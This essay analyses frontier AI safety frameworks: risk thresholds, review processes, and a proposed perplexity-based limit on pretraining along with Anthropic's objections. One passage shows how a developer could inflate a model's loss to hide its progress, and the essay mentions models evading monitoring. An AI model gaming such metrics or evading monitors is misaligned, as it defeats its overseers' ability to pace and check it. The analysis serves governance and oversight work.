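The index that METR used to estimate Anthropic's pace of progress links many benchmarks in this way. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a set of notes on the method, explains that it relies on item response theory, which puts the ability of models and the difficulty of tests on one scale. In its simplest form,

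chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^(difficulty − ability)),

so a model succeeds half the time at a task whose difficulty equals its ability, and about 73% of the time if its ability is one point higher. Researchers can then compare models that took different tests, provided that the tests have enough models in common.

Anthropic built its own version of the index with hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. The companion page *Epoch AI* warns that this version overlaps too little with public data for its scores to be compared directly with the public ones.

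Shared questions also become less useful as models improve. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many subjects, GPT-3 scored 43.9% in 2020, GPT-4 scored 86.4% in 2023 and GPT-4.1 scored 90.2% in 2025, according to the newsletter Understanding AI. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so no model can legitimately score much above 93%, and companies have stopped reporting the results. A developer therefore has to add harder tasks while the old ones still show differences between its models.

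Written reference cases could reveal when a developer starts interpreting the same words differently, which reference tests can't do. A developer could describe a dozen hypothetical models, publish how it would classify each one, and do this again every time it revises its framework. One case might be a model that cuts an expert team's work on a pandemic weapon from five years to two without replacing any specialist. Anthropic's classification of that model would probably have changed in May 2026, and readers would have noticed immediately. A company could choose only easy cases, so outsiders should be able to add their own.

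### Starting from a tolerable risk

A threshold can stay the same over time and still be set at the wrong level. In *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* (2024), Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung proposed that developers state how much risk is too much and use that limit to help set their capability thresholds. They still recommended basing decisions mainly on capability thresholds, because risk estimates are less reliable.

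As an invented example, suppose a company will accept at most one extra successful attack per 1,000 years because of its model. It estimates that 50 people a year attempt such an attack, and that each has a 1 in 100,000 chance of succeeding without the model. The most that the model may add to each person's chance is

0.001 / 50 = 0.00002, or 2 in 100,000.

The capability threshold is therefore a model that triples an attacker's chance of success.

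Stelling and colleagues based their scoring on a later scheme by Campos and colleagues (2025), which connects the threshold to a response. The scheme pairs each "key risk indicator", a measurable sign of danger, with a "key control indicator", a measurable sign that the safeguards work. When a model reaches a given level of danger, the safeguards must reach a matching level of strength. If they can't, the company pauses development or deployment until they can. In the example, the risk indicator is the chance the model adds for each attacker, and the control indicator is the share of attempts the safeguards stop.

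| Chance the model adds per attacker | Extra attacks per year without safeguards | Share of attempts that safeguards must stop |
|---|---|---|
| 2 in 100,000 | 0.001 | None |
| 4 in 100,000 | 0.002 | 50% |
| 20 in 100,000 | 0.01 | 90% |
| 200 in 100,000 | 0.1 | 99% |

A company that published this table could not quietly weaken its safeguards, because it would either miss a number or have to change one. Stelling and colleagues add that a company that states no risk tolerance reveals how much risk it accepts only through the safeguards it chooses, which makes its choice hard for outsiders to challenge.

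The estimate of 50 attackers is the weak point. If there are 500, a model that adds 20 in 100,000 needs safeguards that stop 99% of attempts, not 90%. A company that wanted a looser tier could lower its estimate, and nobody could easily prove it wrong. But critics could dispute a specific number more easily than the word "severe".

Developers can't close this gap by copying each other. Stelling and colleagues calculated that a framework that matched the best existing practice on every criterion would score 75% for governance but only 39% for analysing and evaluating risk. They suggest that other industries offer good models for governance, while some methods for analysing AI risk may still be in development.

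### Tiers that change nothing

According to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, frameworks set out how test results connect to decisions about developing or releasing a model. That suggests checking whether someone can name an action that the company must take only because a model has entered a given tier. If not, the company should merge the tier with its neighbour or remove it.

OpenAI was right to drop its old Medium tier, which failed this check, but it could have kept the information the tier gave by publishing test scores in a consistent format. Google DeepMind's tracked level for weapons passes the check because models that reach it need safeguards. Anthropic's threshold for AI research also passes, but mostly because Anthropic must do research and write reports when a model reaches it.

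If lower tiers gave staff time to prepare, removing them takes that time away. A tier should stay if it requires work to begin on the next set of safeguards, because that is a real action.

A company could pass the check by listing an action it is free to skip. Stelling and colleagues found that most developers use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" even for major steps like pausing development, and often don't make clear who makes the final decision. Actions worded this way shouldn't count towards passing the check. A better rule would name a person, an action and a deadline, as in "the head of security will restrict access to the model's weights within 48 hours".

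### Reviewers who can see the evidence

Outsiders can't check a standard of proof without the evidence the company used. METR had to read the private report to work out that Anthropic's "less than a factor of 2" might mean 1.97.

A developer that picks its own reviewer can look for a lenient one, as some bond issuers did with rating agencies. In April 2026, Anthropic gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request outside reviews of Risk Reports and to approve the company's choice of reviewers. Anthropic must also brief the trust regularly, which should help the trust decide when to request a review.

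Outside reviews of a company's risk ratings can mislead the public if the company can veto their publication. If four of ten reviews conclude that a rating was too low and the company vetoes three of those four, the public sees seven reviews, only one of them critical. The critical share falls from 40% to 14%, even though every published review is honest. Anthropic removed nothing from METR's October review of its misalignment rating, but a reviewer who knows that the company has a veto may still soften a criticism.

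A company and its reviewer could announce each review when it begins, so that people would notice if no report appeared. The company could be allowed to remove specific facts, such as a way to speed up AI research, but not conclusions. The reviewer could then state how much was removed and whether the conclusions depended on it. If some evidence has to stay secret for now, the company could publish a hash of the full report. Readers could then check that the report hadn't been changed if the company released it years later.

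These reviews are slow and need people with rare skills. METR's assessment of Anthropic's pace of research took 11 weeks, and a company may have newer models by the time such a review ends.

Employees can notice a change of interpretation much sooner. In early 2026, Anthropic revised its policy for reporting violations of the Responsible Scaling Policy, adding reporting channels and a way for staff to ask informally about a possible violation. Internal auditors could help too, but seven of the twelve companies that Stelling and colleagues examined scored zero on involving them.

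### OpenAI's proposal for a common number

All of these measures leave each company with its own thresholds. OpenAI has proposed limits that several companies could share. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman argued for "evolving limits" on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Developers would show that they had sufficient safeguards before passing each limit. Downes (2026), in a short commentary with the same title, called this a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. That will be a fair description if companies can move a limit whenever they approach it.

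The proposal refers to perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, had argued eight days earlier that developers should use it to compare their models and to inform shared safety standards. Pachocki is OpenAI's chief scientist. The formula is

perplexity = e^(−average of ln p),

where p is the probability that the model gave to each piece of text that actually came next. If the model gives every correct piece a probability of 1/4, its perplexity is 4, as if it were guessing among four equally likely options. A better model has a lower perplexity. Researchers often use the logarithm of this number, which they call the pretraining loss.

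OpenAI published the loss of 13 of its models, going back to GPT-3.5, on a fixed sample of its own code that it had kept out of training. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculated that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that.

A fixed sample guards well against drift because a given score on it means the same thing in 2026 as in 2022, and nobody has to interpret a phrase such as "reasonably hardened targets". Pachocki suggests common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, that developers would not cross until their ability to understand and monitor AI reached a concrete milestone. This pairs a risk indicator with a control, although the milestone would need to be defined as exactly as the limits.

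Comparing companies is harder. Models divide text into pieces called tokens, and they don't all divide it the same way. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, with a total loss of 100, but one divides it into 100 tokens and the other into 80. Their average losses per token are 1 and 1.25, which gives perplexities of about 2.7 and 3.5. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters would solve this problem, but a model trained on similar text would still have an advantage.

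*OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes these difficulties and a concern that OpenAI's own series may not correct for a change of tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Mowshowitz still wants every leading developer to publish its scores, and thinks trends within each company would be useful even before anyone can compare companies.

### Anthropic's reply

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's loss figures and offered to work on shared measures, but listed three drawbacks of using loss as a limit.

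Loss depends only on pretraining, so it doesn't measure what models learn afterwards through reinforcement learning, in which they practise tasks and get feedback. 凤凰网's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026), a Chinese news report on the exchange, gives some of Kaplan's evidence. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) adds a comparison of GPT-4o with o3. The scores come from Anthropic's internal index of general ability.

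| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About the same as o1 and o3 | 127 |
| GPT-4.5 | Lower than o3 | 137 |
| o1 | About the same as GPT-4o | 142.5 |
| o3 | About the same as GPT-4o | 149 |

A limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before it stopped o3, the more capable model. Mowshowitz also notes that OpenAI's pretraining scores barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. A limit slightly beyond GPT-4's score might therefore have allowed most of the progress between those two models.

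Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimated how much a limit would slow progress, using reasoning models whose weights anyone can download. Among models with the same perplexity, ability still grew 52% as fast as at the frontier of such models (confidence interval 35% to 75%). If leading companies' models behave the same way, which Ivanov considers far from certain, a gain that now takes a year would take almost two under a limit. It might take less, since companies would have a reason to put more effort into everything except pretraining.

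Kaplan's second objection is that a company could easily make its model's loss look worse without weakening the model. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) makes a similar point with the example of a model that never uses the letter Z, which would have a worse loss but could surely still be extremely capable.

The effect of such a trick could be large. Suppose a model gives every correct token a probability of 1/2, for a loss of about 0.69. Its developer then makes it give 1% of the correct tokens, all of them unimportant, a probability of one in a million. The loss rises to

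0.99 × 0.69 + 0.01 × 13.8 ≈ 0.82,

so the model appears worse by 0.13. At OpenAI's recent pace, that would hide roughly ten months of progress. An outside tester might catch such a crude trick by looking at which tokens the model gets wrong, but subtler changes to the training would be harder to find.

Kaplan's remaining objection is that if companies agreed to limit only pretraining, they would rely more on reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks is more likely to give models goals their developers didn't intend. 凤凰网 reports that Anthropic uses thousands of reinforcement learning environments and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents. A limit on the wrong quantity could therefore push companies towards a more dangerous way of building models.

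Kaplan would also track models' overall ability after training, their ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. These measures are closer to the dangers frameworks are meant to address, but they are harder to make. For example, METR's estimate of Anthropic's pace of research spans a wide range.

Larsen and colleagues conclude that a limit on perplexity would be a good way to pace development, but that other ways would be better. They would accept it as one part of a larger scheme and think it is harder to game than a promise to write a convincing safety argument. That seems right. Companies could publish their models' perplexity now as a common record of progress, but the evidence so far is too weak to use perplexity alone to decide which models must wait.

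### When a precise threshold is wrong

A precise but mistaken threshold can mislead people more than a vague one, especially if its precision makes them stop looking for other evidence. For example, a limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 but not o3, the more capable model, even though everyone could have agreed about which model had crossed it. A vague rule about "highly capable models" would at least have let assessors look at what each model could do.

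A fixed rule can also make the evidence worse. In 2024, Anthropic finished a round of tests three days after its deadline, and its staff used the extra time to get better at drawing out the model's abilities. Meeting the deadline would have improved Anthropic's compliance record but weakened the tests. Anthropic concluded that it needed a more flexible policy and a better process for tracking its own compliance.

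A company can keep a numerical threshold without trusting it too much by also publishing the danger it stands for. A model below the threshold would still enter the tier if other evidence showed that danger, but a model above it would stay in the tier even if someone judged it harmless. This makes the tier stricter and will sometimes put safe models in it, so the company also needs a way to replace a threshold that turns out to be wrong.

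Timing matters most when a new threshold is looser than the one it replaces. If a looser threshold applied only to models whose training began after its publication, a company couldn't rewrite the rule to release a model it had already built. The restriction might also hold back a useful model because of a threshold that nobody still defends. In that case, the company could ask for an exception, and an outside reviewer would decide whether the evidence against the old threshold was good enough. Stricter thresholds could take effect at once.
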